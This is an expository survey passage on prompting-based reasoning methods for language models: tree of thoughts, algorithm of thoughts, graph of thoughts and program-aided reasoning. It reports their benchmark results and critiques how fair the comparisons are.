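1. **What a thought is.** A thought should be small enough that the model can write several different, plausible ones, and big enough that an evaluator can tell whether it helps. A single token is usually too small to judge. In the Game of 24 a thought is one equation, and in a crossword it is one word.
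2. **How the model generates candidates.** It can sample each one separately from the same prompt, which works well for something like a paragraph, where two samples will rarely match. For short thoughts, separate samples tend to repeat each other, so the prompt asks the model to propose a list of different ones in a single call.
3. **How the evaluator judges them.** It can value each partial solution separately, with a score from 1 to 10 or a label such as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". It can also compare several and vote for the most promising, which is easier when quality is hard to put a number on, as in writing.
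4. **Which search to use.** Yao and colleagues tried breadth-first and depth-first search.

### Breadth-first search on 4, 9, 10 and 13

Breadth-first search extends all its surviving partial solutions by one thought before going any deeper. If it keeps b of them at a time, it works like this:

1. Start with the question alone.
2. Generate several next thoughts for each partial solution it has kept.
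3. Have the evaluator score all the resulting partial solutions.
4. Keep the b best and drop the rest.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the solutions are long enough, then return the best one.

Take the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13, with b = 2. Suppose the model proposes three first steps:

- 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10
- 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 6, 9 and 13
- 4 + 9 = 13, which leaves 10, 13 and 13

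The evaluator tries a few combinations of the remaining numbers. With 10, 13 and 13, it gets 36 by adding all three and 39 from (13 − 10) × 13. It finds nothing closer and correctly labels the numbers "impossible", so the search drops this branch.

In the second round, the first branch can continue with 10 − 4 = 6, leaving 4 and 6, or with 4 + 4 = 8, leaving 8 and 10. The second branch can continue with 13 − 9 = 4, leaving 4 and 6, or with 13 − 6 = 7, leaving 7 and 9. Of these pairs, only 4 and 6 can make 24, so the search keeps the two partial solutions that leave this pair. The third round multiplies them, giving (13 − 9) × (10 − 4) = 24.

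In the real experiment b was 5, and the model judged every candidate three times.

### Depth-first search on crosswords

A Game of 24 solution always takes three steps, while a five-by-five crossword has ten clues and can take up to ten steps. For the crosswords, Yao and colleagues therefore used depth-first search, which follows the most promising path until it finishes or reaches a dead end.

At each step, the program uses the words already on the board to work out which letters are fixed in the remaining answers. The model suggests words for those clues, with a confidence level for each, and the search fills in the best suggestion. The model then assesses whether every remaining clue still has a possible answer. If it finds a clue that doesn't, the search removes the last word and tries the next suggestion.

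For example, with "tasks" in the first row and "motor" in the second, the first column has to start with "tm". Its clue is "To heap", and no English word for that starts with "tm", so the search removes the last word it placed. It runs for at most 100 steps and returns the fullest board it reached.

### The original results

Yao and colleagues ran their experiments with GPT-4 in May 2023. For the Game of 24, they used 100 fairly hard puzzles from a website that ranks puzzles by how long people take to solve them.

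| Method | Puzzles solved (%) |
|---|---|
| One direct answer | 7.3 |
| One chain of thought | 4.0 |
| Vote among 100 chains | 9.0 |
| At least one right among 100 direct answers | 33 |
| At least one right among 100 chains | 49 |
| Tree, keeping one partial solution | 45 |
| Tree, keeping five | 74 |

The jump from 4% to 74% made the method famous, but it compares a single chain with a large search. A fairer comparison is with 100 chains, which reached 49%. The tree cost $0.74 per puzzle and the 100 chains cost $0.47, but spending the difference on about 60 more chains would be unlikely to close the 25-point gap. The 49% also assumes a perfect checker that recognizes any correct answer among the chains. The tree still did better, so it must have found solutions that independent chains rarely reach.

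Other runs have given lower scores. *Adaptive Graph of Thoughts* (2025) cites one in which tree of thoughts with GPT-4 solved 41% of 100 randomly chosen puzzles, which should, if anything, have been easier.

On 20 crosswords, the researchers also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. The figures are percentages of letters, words and whole puzzles:

| Method | Letters | Words | Puzzles |
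|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 38.7 | 14 | 0 |
| Chain of thought | 40.6 | 15.6 | 1 |
| Tree | 78 | 60 | 20 |
| Tree without pruning | 65.4 | 41.5 | 5 |
| Tree without backtracking | 54.6 | 20 | 5 |

Without backtracking, the tree got only slightly more words right than a single chain. However, that version could take only 20 steps, compared with 100 for the full search, which may explain some of the loss.

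Pruning helped on average, but it also discarded some correct answers. GPT-4 did not recognise some rare words, such as "agend", an old form of "agendum", and sometimes classified a correctly solved board as impossible. Without pruning, the search found the full solution to four puzzles, including three that the pruned search had missed, but it returned only one of the four because its rule for choosing the final board was poor.

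The gains were much smaller on ordinary benchmarks. For these, the model wrote five strategies, voted for one, wrote five solutions based on it and voted again. Accuracy rose from 86% with a single chain to 90% on GSM8K, and from 82% to 83% on StrategyQA. Each test had 100 questions, so gains of four questions and one question could easily be chance. Yao and colleagues say that GPT-4 was already good at such problems and that StrategyQA mostly tests knowledge. A plain vote among several chains might have gained as much on GSM8K, but they did not report one.

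Another task was to write a short passage of four paragraphs, each ending with a given random sentence. Some of the paper's authors compared passages without knowing which method had produced them, and preferred the tree's version 41 times and the single chain's 21 times, with 38 ties. But when GPT-4 scored the passages, those produced by repeatedly revising a direct answer scored slightly higher (7.67 out of 10) than the tree's (7.56).

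### Generator or evaluator?

A tree can fail because the model never suggests the right step or because the evaluator rejects it. Yao and colleagues separated the two by giving one job to GPT-4 and the other to the weaker GPT-3.5. These are the percentages of Game of 24 puzzles solved:

| | GPT-4 evaluates | GPT-3.5 evaluates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 generates | 74 | 64 |
| GPT-3.5 generates | 31 | 19 |

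Using a weaker generator lowered the score by 43 to 45 points, compared with 10 to 12 for a weaker evaluator. On this puzzle, suggesting good steps is therefore harder than evaluating them.

Other tasks demand more of the evaluator. *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (Chen, White and colleagues, 2024) compared tree search with re-ranking, in which the model writes five complete programs and the evaluator picks one. The model was CodeLlama-13B, a small open model, and its tasks were to turn questions into database queries and write short programs for GSM8K problems.

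To find out how accurate an evaluator has to be, the study used artificial evaluators that scored each program against the known correct answer, then reversed the score a chosen share of the time. Tree search did worse than re-ranking when the evaluator was right 80% of the time or less, and better at about 90%. It also took at least 10 to 20 times as long as re-ranking.

Tree search is more sensitive to bad scores than re-ranking because it uses them early. If a wrong partial program scores highly, the search builds on it and hardly explores anything else. Re-ranking uses the scores only once, after the model has written five independent programs.

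Real evaluators mostly fell short. Given one right and one wrong program, GPT-4-Turbo scored the right one higher about 76% of the time on the database tasks, and GPT-3.5 did so 64–67% of the time. Giving GPT-3.5 information on whether each program ran and what it returned raised its accuracy to about 90%, a larger gain than switching to GPT-4-Turbo.

Even then, tree search showed no clear advantage over re-ranking. With the evaluator that gave the best results on Spider, one of the database benchmarks, re-ranking got 70.3% of the questions right and tree search got 67.5%. On GSM8K, tree search scored a few points higher, but the difference was not statistically significant.

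GPT-4-Turbo judged programs for GSM8K problems with 94% accuracy, which is above the threshold. Chen and colleagues did not use it in the full searches because of the cost, so they did not test whether a strong evaluator would make tree search worthwhile on GSM8K. The programs also came from a much weaker model, which probably made them easier for GPT-4-Turbo to judge than its own.

GPT-3.5 did little harm as an evaluator on the Game of 24 because partial solutions there are unusually easy to judge. An evaluator that sees 4 and 6 can simply multiply them. The search also keeps five partial solutions, so a good one survives an evaluator's mistake as long as it still ranks in the top five. A half-written database query is much harder to judge. Chen and colleagues found in early trials that models struggled to evaluate partial programs, so their search had the model complete each one before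 scoring it.

### When models check their own answers

Most versions of tree of thoughts use the same model to generate and evaluate partial solutions, which works only if the model can detect its own mistakes.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to answer a question, review the answer and answer again. On 200 GSM8K problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. On CommonsenseQA, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review. The wrong options in CommonsenseQA often look relevant, and the prompt to find problems seems to have led the model to switch to one of them.

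Earlier papers had reported gains from self-correction. Huang and colleagues found that some of these gains came from using the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. With that help, GPT-3.5's score on CommonsenseQA rose to 89.7%. But someone who has the correct answers does not need the model, and on a multiple-choice question, being told that an answer is wrong already rules out one option.

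Another reported gain came from a weak first prompt. In a constrained writing task, the revision prompt had described the constraints better than the first prompt. When the researchers put the full instructions in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% on its first attempt and 75.1% after revising.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, compared GPT-4's own checking with a program that never made mistakes. In both cases the model could try up to 15 times, and it saw its earlier attempts. In a third version, the researchers removed the feedback. GPT-4 answered the same prompt up to 25 times until the program accepted an answer. The table gives the percentage of 100 problems solved:

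| Task | One answer | GPT-4 checks | Program checks | 25 fresh tries, program checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 42 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 44 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 72 |
| Blocksworld with disguised names | 4 | 0 | 10 | 14 |

(In graph colouring, the model gives each point in a network a colour so that no two connected points match.)

GPT-4's checking made results worse on three of the four tasks, mainly by rejecting correct answers. It rejected 96% of correct colourings and 21% of correct Game of 24 solutions, sometimes after calculating that the expression equalled 24.

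Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of the feedback hardly matters and that most of the gain comes from having enough guesses and a reliable checker. This holds for three of the tasks. In ordinary Blocksworld, though, telling the model which move had failed raised its score from 60% to 87%, compared with 72% when it had 25 fresh tries.

These experiments used models from 2023, and later models may judge their own work better. But when a program can check the work, there is still little reason to have the model do it.

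In the Game of 24, four numbers allow nearly 13,000 different expressions, and a short program can try them all in a moment. The puzzle is useful for studying how a model searches, but success on it does not make tree of thoughts a sensible way to solve it.

### Writing the search inside one chain

Tree of thoughts stops and restarts the model for every suggestion and every judgement. *Algorithm of Thoughts* (Sel, Al-Tawaha and colleagues, 2024) instead has the model search in one continuous piece of text. The examples in its prompt include the search's dead ends, whereas ordinary chain-of-thought examples show only the path that worked.

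In one example, the numbers are 11, 10, 5 and 1. After some failed starts, the model tries 11 + 1 = 12, leaving 12, 10 and 5. It adds 12 and 10 to get 22, then lists the results of combining 22 and 5 (27, 17, 110 and 4.4), none of which is 24. It then subtracts 10 from 12, which also fails. Finally, it multiplies 12 by 10 to get 120, divides by 5 to get 24, and writes the answer. The model backtracks without an outside program controlling the search.

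On the same 100 puzzles that Yao and colleagues used, GPT-4 solved 71% with Algorithm of Thoughts in a single call, about the same as the 69% that Sel and colleagues report for tree of thoughts. Tree of thoughts needed 109 calls per puzzle, with 13,900 input tokens and 5,500 output tokens, while Algorithm of Thoughts used 5,450 and about 1,000. The repeated input would explain why tree of thoughts cost more than 100 chains even though it generated fewer tokens.

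About a quarter of the failures had nothing to do with the search. In 3% of the puzzles the model found a solution but kept looking, and in 4% it had the right steps but wrote the final expression incorrectly. It hit the token limit in another 9%.

The crossword comparison is less convincing. Sel and colleagues report 52% of words correct for their method and 46.5% for tree of thoughts. They say they took the 46.5% from the original tree of thoughts paper, but that paper gives 60%, which would put tree of thoughts ahead.

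Training on such searches also worked. GPT-3.5 solved 3% of the puzzles with either kind of prompt. After training on 900 examples, it solved 63% when the examples showed searches and 12% when they were ordinary chains.

When a model writes out its search as one long text, it can lose track of where it is in the search. On Blocksworld, GPT-4 scored 45% with Algorithm of Thoughts and 82% with a later prompt from Sel and colleagues that restates the current position.

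### Tree of thoughts as heuristic search

Yao and colleagues took the idea for tree of thoughts from research on search, which computer scientists have studied since the 1950s. Sharon (2026), in *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem*, describes the method in that field's terms and asks which of the field's results apply to it.

A classical search such as the A* algorithm ranks each partial solution n by

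$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

where g is the cost so far and h, the heuristic, estimates the cost still to come. For a route across a city, g could be the distance already travelled and h the straight-line distance to the destination. A straight line is never longer than the real route. As long as h never overestimates the remaining cost, A* is guaranteed to find the cheapest solution.

In tree of thoughts, the evaluator's score takes the place of h, but it usually estimates the chance of success, not the remaining cost. Taking the negative logarithm of a probability turns it into something like a cost, but the result can still be too high. None of the systems in Sharon's survey calculates h from an explicit model of the problem. Any heuristic they use is a trained model's estimate, so they all lose the guarantee, including those that run A* itself.

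Language models also violate assumptions that classical algorithms depend on. Asking a model for next steps twice can produce two different lists, so there is no guarantee that a search has tried every option. Two branches can also reach the same position without the program detecting it. In the example with 4, 9, 10 and 13, both surviving branches ended with 4 and 6. A classical search would detect the duplicate and drop one, which is easy with numbers but hard when each branch is a paragraph of reasoning.

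Some systems avoid the separate evaluator. Pendurkar and Sharon (2025) score each partial solution by dividing its number of steps by the probability the model assigned to those steps, and extend the lowest-scoring one first. A three-step path with probability 0.3 scores 10, so it goes before a two-step path with probability 0.1, which scores 20. This assumes that high-probability steps are also the ones that lead to a solution.

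### Recent variants

A tree also needs branches that differ, and raising the sampling temperature does not reliably produce them. The system in *STATe-of-Thoughts* (Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues, 2026) chooses a different approach for each branch from a fixed list, then writes the branch's opening words itself. A branch meant to argue by example might have to begin with "For example".

The test used creative writing prompts and counted how many of eight responses were really different. At temperature 1, the proposed method averaged 4.9, compared with 2.8 for ordinary tree of thoughts and 3.0 for plain chain-of-thought. A language model also rated the proposed method's responses higher. The trees were only one step deep, so the result is evidence about branching but provides little evidence about search.

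Newer methods have also raised scores on the Game of 24. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) reports 81%, taking the better of two runs and using about 15,300 tokens per puzzle. *Multi-chain Graph Refinement and Selection for Reliable Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports 100%. Its method works forwards from the four numbers and backwards from 24, and a program looks for a match between the two. Because the program does part of the search, the score does not measure the language model alone.

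### The Game of 24 without a tree

Reasoning models can try a step, see that it fails and go back within a single chain, which ordinary models rarely do, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on that model. By 2025, some of them could solve many Game of 24 puzzles without any outside search. *A Fragile Number Sense* (2025) tested three of them on an easier and a harder set, with these results in percent:

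| Model | Easier set | Harder set |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86 | 65 |
| o3 | 85 | 22 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 62 | 32 |

These puzzles may have been easier than the ones Yao and colleagues used, so the scores cannot be compared directly with the tree's 74%. But in 2023, a single chain of thought from GPT-4 solved 4% of Yao's puzzles.

The models' mistakes had also changed. In *Large Language Models in Numberland* (2025), o1 made no arithmetic errors on the harder puzzles. It failed because it stopped searching too early and answered that no solution existed. Some other reasoning models kept searching until they crashed.

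All of these models are more than a year old, and newer ones are much better at planning problems, which also require search. How much a model searches still seems to matter. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) reconstructed the search trees in models' written reasoning during a game tournament and found that models with larger trees won more often. GPT-OSS-120B searched more and won more at its high effort setting than at medium, although the high setting also gives it more tokens for everything else.

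## Graph of thoughts: splitting a task and merging the parts

In a tree of thoughts, each partial solution continues exactly one earlier one. If one branch solves half of a problem and another solves the other half, the search can keep both, but it has no step for combining them. *Graph of Thoughts* (Besta, Blach and colleagues, 2023) added this step and called it aggregation.

They treat each piece of text that the model writes as a point in a graph, which is a network of points and arrows. An arrow leads from one thought to another if the model was told to use the first when writing the second. Three operations build the graph:

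- **Generate** makes one or more new thoughts from a single earlier one, as chains and trees do.
- **Refine** has the model improve a thought. The researchers draw this as an arrow from the thought back to itself.
- **Aggregate** makes one new thought from several. Merging thoughts $v_1, \dots, v_k$ into a new thought $v^+$ adds the arrows $(v_1, v^+), \dots, (v_k, v^+)$.

A tree can't include the third operation, because only one arrow may lead to each of its thoughts.

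A program called the controller sends the prompts, collects the answers and keeps the thoughts with the best scores. It follows a plan that the user writes beforehand, which specifies how to divide the problem, which operations to run, and in what order. The model only generates the thoughts.

### Sorting 32 digits

The researchers' main example is sorting a list of digits from 0 to 9. GPT-3.5 struggled with long lists because it lost or added copies of repeated digits. The plan for 32 digits follows merge sort, a standard algorithm:

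1. The model splits the list into two lists of 16.
2. It sorts each half five times, and the controller keeps the best attempt at each.
3. It merges the two sorted halves ten times, and the controller keeps the best merged list.
4. It tries ten times to repair that list, and the controller again keeps the best result.

This takes 31 responses for one list. In the run that Besta and colleagues print, only one of the five attempts at each half was correct. The other four were identical, with one digit missing, so a vote would have chosen the wrong list both times. None of the ten merges was correct, but the best was missing only one 1. Nine of the ten repairs still contained errors, and one of those had ten. The other repair was correct, although the model had listed the wrong digits as missing.

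The method therefore depends on a score that can find one good attempt among many bad ones. For sorting, the score is a count of errors:

$$\text{errors} = X + Y$$

X is the number of neighbouring pairs in the wrong order. Y is the sum of the differences between each digit's count in the input and its count in the output.

Suppose the input is 4, 1, 3, 1, 2 and the model returns 1, 2, 4, 3, 3. The 4 comes just before a smaller number, so X = 1. The output is missing a 1 and has an extra 3, so Y = 2 and the total is 3. A correctly sorted list scores 0, but the score can understate disorder. In the list 5, 6, 7, 8, 1, 2, 3, 4, every digit is in the wrong place, but only one adjacent pair, 8 and 1, is out of order, so it counts as one error.

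### Latency and volume

Besta and colleagues also make a theoretical case for graphs, based on two measures. Latency is the number of steps from the first thought to the final one. Volume is the number of earlier thoughts that could have influenced the final one, meaning those with a path of arrows leading to it.

In the table, N is the total number of thoughts and k is the number of chains or branches. The last two columns use 22 thoughts as an example, with three chains for voting and two branches per split for the tree and the graph. The graph splits one thought into two, four and then eight, then merges them back into four, two and one.

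| Structure | Latency | Volume | Latency with 22 thoughts | Volume with 22 thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single chain | N | N | 21 | 21 |
| Several chains, for voting | N/k | N/k | 7 | 7 |
| Tree | log_k N | about log_k N | 4 | 4 |
| Graph that splits and merges | log_k N | N | 6 | 21 |

The graph is the only structure in which the final thought can draw on all the others after only a few steps.

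This comparison assumes that every thought requires the same computation and time. But merging two lists of 64 digits means reading and writing about eight times as much as sorting a list of 16. The low latency also requires running the branches in parallel. In *Framework of Thoughts*, Fricke, Malberg and Groh (2026) found that a graph for sorting 128 numbers took 259 seconds per list when the calls ran one after another and 30 seconds when they ran in parallel.

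Volume measures possible influence, so a large volume doesn't guarantee a correct answer. In one of the 2023 examples, the model counted how often a text named each country by counting in four passages and adding the results. The final count drew on the whole text and every addition was correct, but it missed one mention of Argentina and one of Italy because the passage counts had missed them. Volume also leaves out influence that doesn't pass through the model's text. A vote depends on every chain, but a program counts the votes, so the table gives voting the volume of only one chain.

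### The 2023 experiments

Besta and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on four tasks. Three were sorting digits, finding the numbers that two sets have in common, and counting country names in a text, with 100 inputs each. The fourth was merging four overlapping non-disclosure agreements into one, with 50 inputs.

The best-known result is for lists of 128 digits, where the graph's median error was about 62% lower than the tree's and its cost was more than 31% lower. The reduction in error grew with list length. Compared with a second version of the tree, which had fewer branches but more rounds, the graph's median error was only negligibly lower at 32 digits, but about 61% lower at 64 and 69% lower at 128. Compared with a single chain of thought, the graph's median error was about 65% lower at 64 digits, but its cost was much higher.

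Fricke and colleagues repeated the sorting test with GPT-3.5 on 50 lists of 128 numbers. The tree averaged 18.4 errors at 15.9 cents per list, and the graph averaged 12.7 errors at 5.0 cents. The graph was again better and cheaper, but it reduced errors by only 31%. This is a reduction in the average, whereas the original figure was based on medians, so the two need not match. Tuning the settings on separate lists lowered the averages only slightly, to 18.2 errors for the tree and 12.1 for the graph.

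In that rerun, the model using the tree tried to sort all 128 numbers in every attempt, while the model using the graph started from eight lists of 16. The graph made the first step easier because a person had already worked out how to divide the problem. The comparison shows that splitting and merging together beat repeated attempts at the whole list, but not that a model can find a useful graph by itself.

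Besta and colleagues also left out their results for sampling several chains, which they said added no relevant insights. They describe that method as keeping the chain with the best score. It would have been an important baseline here, because it could use the graph's budget to make many complete attempts at sorting the list and keep the one with the fewest errors. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the gain over a single chain came from the graph and how much from having more attempts to choose from.

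Ordinary code can also do three of the four tasks exactly, given a list of country names for the counting task. These three make errors easy to measure, but no one needs a language model to do them.

### Does the score use the correct answer?

A score that guides a search should not depend on the answer to be found. Only some of the four tasks meet this condition.

For sorting, the score depends only on the input and the output. The sorting example in the official software, SPCL's *Graph of Thoughts*, calculates this score and checks the output against the correct answer in two separate operations. But to calculate the score, a program has to count how often each digit occurs in the input, and with those counts it could sort the list itself by writing out the digits in order.

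For set intersection and keyword counting, the search uses the correct answer to score attempts, according to the paper's definitions. The set intersection score counts the correct elements an attempt leaves out and the wrong ones it includes. The keyword counting score measures how far an attempt's counts are from the correct ones. The plans for both tasks use these scores to decide which attempts to keep.

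For one passage in the country example, seven of the model's ten counts were identical, with four errors each. Only one count had a single error, and the controller kept it. A vote would have chosen the count with four errors. On a new text, making the controller's choice would require already having a reliable count.

In the document-merging task, the model scores each merged agreement without a correct answer to compare it with. It gives one rating from 0 to 10 for how little the agreement repeats and another for how much information it keeps, and the score is the harmonic mean of the two. The same kind of rating both guides the search and measures the final result, so an agreement that benefits from a weakness in the model's judgement would be overrated at both stages.

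These problems most affect the comparison with direct answers and single chains, because those methods had no selection step. The problems matter less for the comparison with the tree, which also selects among attempts by score.

### Choosing the graph automatically

Later researchers have tried to remove the need for a hand-written plan. In *ARIES* (Gimenes, Cao and colleagues, 2025), one copy of a language model chooses the next operation based on the current graph, and another copy carries it out. The system samples each choice five times and uses the most frequent one.

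On the HumanEval programming problems, Llama 3.1 405B scored 77.4% with one direct answer and 89.0% with ARIES. Three fixed graphs with automatically tuned settings scored between 60.1% and 67.5%. The paper's headline gain of 29 points is over the worst of these graphs, and the gain over a direct answer is 11.6 points. ARIES also ran the model's code against test cases and had the model repair code that failed, so some of that 11.6-point gain probably came from the tests.

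The reported cost was 5.3 calls per problem. This can hardly include the calls for choosing operations, since a single choice takes five.

The results for sorting were much worse on long lists. These are the average numbers of errors, with the lowest result among the three fixed graphs:

| Numbers to sort | One direct answer | Best fixed graph | ARIES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
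| 64 | 5.07 | 2.22 | 9.15 |
| 128 | 12.75 | 12.65 | 32.74 |

ARIES helped on the shortest lists but made more errors than a single direct answer on the longer ones. At 128 numbers, even the best fixed graph did no better than one direct answer, although finding its settings had taken thousands of calls. GPT-3.5 had gained much from a graph at this length, but this stronger model did not. With the smaller Llama 3.1 70B, choosing the graph automatically did worse than the fixed graphs at every length.

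Framework of Thoughts, software by Fricke and colleagues, lets an operation add or remove later operations while the graph is running. To prevent conflicts between parallel branches, an operation may change only those later operations that can't be reached without passing through it. However, their sorting test used a fixed graph designed by hand, so their results provide little evidence about whether changing the graph as it runs improves accuracy.

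Riesen and von Niederhäusern (2026), in *Reinforced Graph of Thoughts*, trained a small neural network to build the graph one layer at a time. A person still defines the available operations, such as splitting a list or adding up its numbers. To keep training cheap, they measured how often GPT-3.5 succeeded at each problem size, then replaced it with a simulation that succeeded equally often. Across five tasks, the network solved 94% of problems at the sizes it had trained on and 75% over all sizes tested. It used splitting more as problems grew, as a good planner should. But these results come from the simulation, and on most of the tasks the network was also told whether its last step had produced a correct result, which a real user often would not know.

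### Chain, tree and network on the same questions

Huang (2026), in *Reasoning Topology Matters*, tested a graph method called Network-of-Thought on more familiar benchmarks. The model first drafts a graph of facts, subgoals, constraints and conclusions, each with a confidence level. A controller then picks an unresolved point, favoring those that are uncertain, that other points depend on, or that contradict something. The model works on that point and may add new ones. The process repeats until the conclusions reach a confidence of 0.8 or the system hits a limit.

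A chain took one call per question, the tree 29 and the network about 12. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the same rule-based scoring for all three methods. (ProofWriter asks whether a statement is true, false or unknown, given a set of facts and rules.)

| Benchmark | Model | Chain | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | GPT-4o-mini | 89.5 | 82.0 | 69.5 |
| GSM8K | Llama 3.3 70B | 91.0 | 91.5 | 76.5 |
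| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-72B | 82.0 | 91.5 | 63.5 |
| Game of 24 | GPT-4o-mini | 58.0 | 75.0 | 11.0 |
| Game of 24 | Llama 3.3 70B | 48.0 | 61.0 | 59.0 |
| Game of 24 | Qwen2.5-72B | 48.0 | 38.0 | 38.0 |
| HotpotQA | GPT-4o-mini | 86.3 | 73.3 | 72.3 |
| HotpotQA | Llama 3.3 70B | 68.0 | 73.3 | 73.0 |
| HotpotQA | Qwen2.5-72B | 72.3 | 77.3 | 73.7 |
| ProofWriter | GPT-4o-mini | 43.3 | 49.0 | 51.7 |
| ProofWriter | Llama 3.3 70B | 79.7 | 57.7 | 61.7 |
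| ProofWriter | Qwen2.5-72B | 76.3 | 65.0 | 70.7 |

The chain beat the network on ProofWriter by 11 to 22 points with the two larger models, although Huang had expected ProofWriter and HotpotQA to suit the network best because their questions require combining several pieces of evidence. The network's clearest gains were on GSM8K with Qwen and on the Game of 24 with GPT-4o-mini, two tasks that Huang had not expected to need a network.

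When the same language model judged all three methods' answers on HotpotQA with GPT-4o-mini, the chain scored 95.7%, the network 91.0% and the tree 88.0%. The paper's main table shows the network ahead of the chain, 91.0% to 86.3%, but there the chain's answers were scored with a stricter text comparison, while the network's were judged by the language model.

The tree was also a weak baseline. It solved only 11% of the Game of 24 puzzles with GPT-4o-mini, whereas Fricke and colleagues got 63% from a tree with the stronger GPT-4o. The comparison also didn't give each method the same amount of compute. On GSM8K with GPT-4o-mini, the network used about 16 times as many tokens as the chain and was less accurate. Where the network did beat the chain, as it did with Qwen on GSM8K, a vote among several chains might have improved accuracy as much.

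Choosing which point to work on next made little consistent difference. In one experiment on ProofWriter, Llama scored 63.3% with points picked at random and 52.7% with the standard controller.

### Where merging helps

Merging helps most when a task splits into parts that the model can solve separately and combining the results is easier than solving the whole task. Long lists of digits met these conditions for GPT-3.5, as did lists of 64 digits for Llama 3.1 405B with a fixed graph.

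Results depend heavily on how easily the parts combine. To intersect two sets, the model can compare each half of the second set with the first, then join the two results. In Besta and colleagues' printed example, all ten attempts at joining the results were correct. Gimenes and colleagues found that merging always succeeded for set intersection and programming problems, but only 60% of the time when sorting 32 numbers. Combining eight sorted lists into one takes seven merges. If each had a 60% chance of success and the model got one attempt at each, all seven would succeed less than 3% of the time. Repeated attempts improve these odds only if the score distinguishes good merges from bad ones.

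The evidence of a benefit for merging documents, a task ordinary code can't do well, comes from the model's own ratings. On questions that combine facts from several sources, the network did slightly better than the chain with two models under the stricter scoring, but worse with GPT-4o-mini under both scoring methods.

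## Program-aided reasoning: letting code do the calculation

Ordinary code could have solved most of the tasks in the first graph-of-thoughts experiments. In program-aided reasoning, the language model writes its reasoning steps as a short program, and a computer runs the program to get the answer.

Two teams introduced the idea at almost the same time: Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *PAL*, short for "program-aided language models", and Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*. PAL works like this:

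1. The prompt contains a few exemplars, each with a question and a Python program that solves it. The exemplars leave out the final answer.
2. The model writes a program for the new question.
3. A Python interpreter, the software that carries out Python code, runs the program. Its output is the answer.

In one problem, a bakery bakes 200 loaves, sells 93 in the morning and 39 in the afternoon, and gets 6 unsold loaves back from a grocery store. The question is how many loaves are left. A correct program might be:

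```
loaves_baked = 200
loaves_sold = 93 + 39
loaves_returned = 6
answer = loaves_baked - loaves_sold + loaves_returned
```

This gives 74. The chain of thought that Gao and colleagues print for the same problem calculates 200 − 132 − 6 and gets 62, because it subtracts the returned loaves instead of adding them. The error is in the plan, not the arithmetic, so an interpreter could not have fixed it. If the last line of the program had a minus sign before "loaves_returned", Python would also return 62.

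Variable names make no difference to Python, but they help the model keep track of what each number stands for. When Gao and colleagues replaced them with single letters in the exemplars, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.8% to 59.0%. Adding comments that explained each letter raised it to 69.0%.

### The first results

Gao and colleagues used Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model of the time. They also made a harder version of GSM8K, called GSM-Hard, by replacing one number in each problem with a random number of up to seven digits. These are some of their results, in percent:

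| Benchmark | Direct answers | Chain of thought | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.7 | 65.6 | 72.0 |
| GSM-Hard | 5.0 | 23.1 | 61.2 |
| MultiArith | 44.0 | 95.9 | 99.2 |
| Working out dates | 49.9 | 64.8 | 76.2 |
| Counting objects | 37.6 | 73.0 | 96.7 |
| Repeat Copy | 81.3 | 68.8 | 90.6 |

(The paper's text gives slightly different figures for GSM-Hard, 20.1% for the chain and 61.5% for the program.)

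Programs beat chains by only 6.4 points on GSM8K, and by 2.4 points when each method used the most common answer from 40 samples. The gap was 38 points on GSM-Hard, which puts larger numbers in the same problems. In 16 of 25 cases compared, the model's chains for the original and altered problems had nearly identical wording, so the larger numbers had mostly caused mistakes in the arithmetic rather than the plan.

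In the Repeat Copy benchmark, a model must follow instructions such as writing the word "duck" four times with a "quack" halfway through. Direct answers did better than chains of thought, but only by four of the benchmark's 32 questions.

A model also has to be good enough at writing code. With text-davinci-001, an early version of GPT-3, chains scored 26.5% on GSM8K and programs 8.6%. With text-davinci-002, programs scored 65.8% and chains 46.9%. With text-davinci-003, the programs' lead shrank to 4.5 points because chains had improved more than programs.

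### Questions about company accounts

Chen and colleagues tested their version on three benchmarks about financial reports, where a question might need several figures from a table. The numbers often run into the millions. The table shows Codex's accuracy in percent, with GSM8K for comparison:

| Benchmark | One chain | Vote among 40 chains | One program | Vote among 40 programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
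| FinQA | 40.4 | 44.4 | 64.5 | 68.1 |
| ConvFinQA | 45.6 | 47.9 | 64.6 | 67.3 |
| TAT-QA | 61.4 | 63.2 | 69.0 | 70.2 |
| GSM8K | 63.1 | 78.0 | 71.6 | 80.0 |

On GSM8K, a vote among 40 chains beat a single program, but on FinQA the vote added only 4 points while a single program added 24. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to the model's mistakes with large numbers. A vote is unlikely to correct these mistakes, because the right total can win only if several chains reach it exactly. Rounding does not explain the gap, since the researchers accepted any chain's answer within 0.1% of the correct one.

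GPT-4 gained too. Writing programs raised its accuracy from 58.2% to 74.0% on FinQA and from 92.0% to 97.2% on GSM8K.

A plain calculator helped much less than programs did. When software recalculated the equations in Codex's chains, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 63.1% to 65.4%, compared with 71.6% for programs. The calculator could correct only the equations it recognised in the text, while a program can also repeat an operation or solve for an unknown. Chen and colleagues give the example of a calculation with 50 additions, which a program can do in a short loop but which would let errors add up in a chain.

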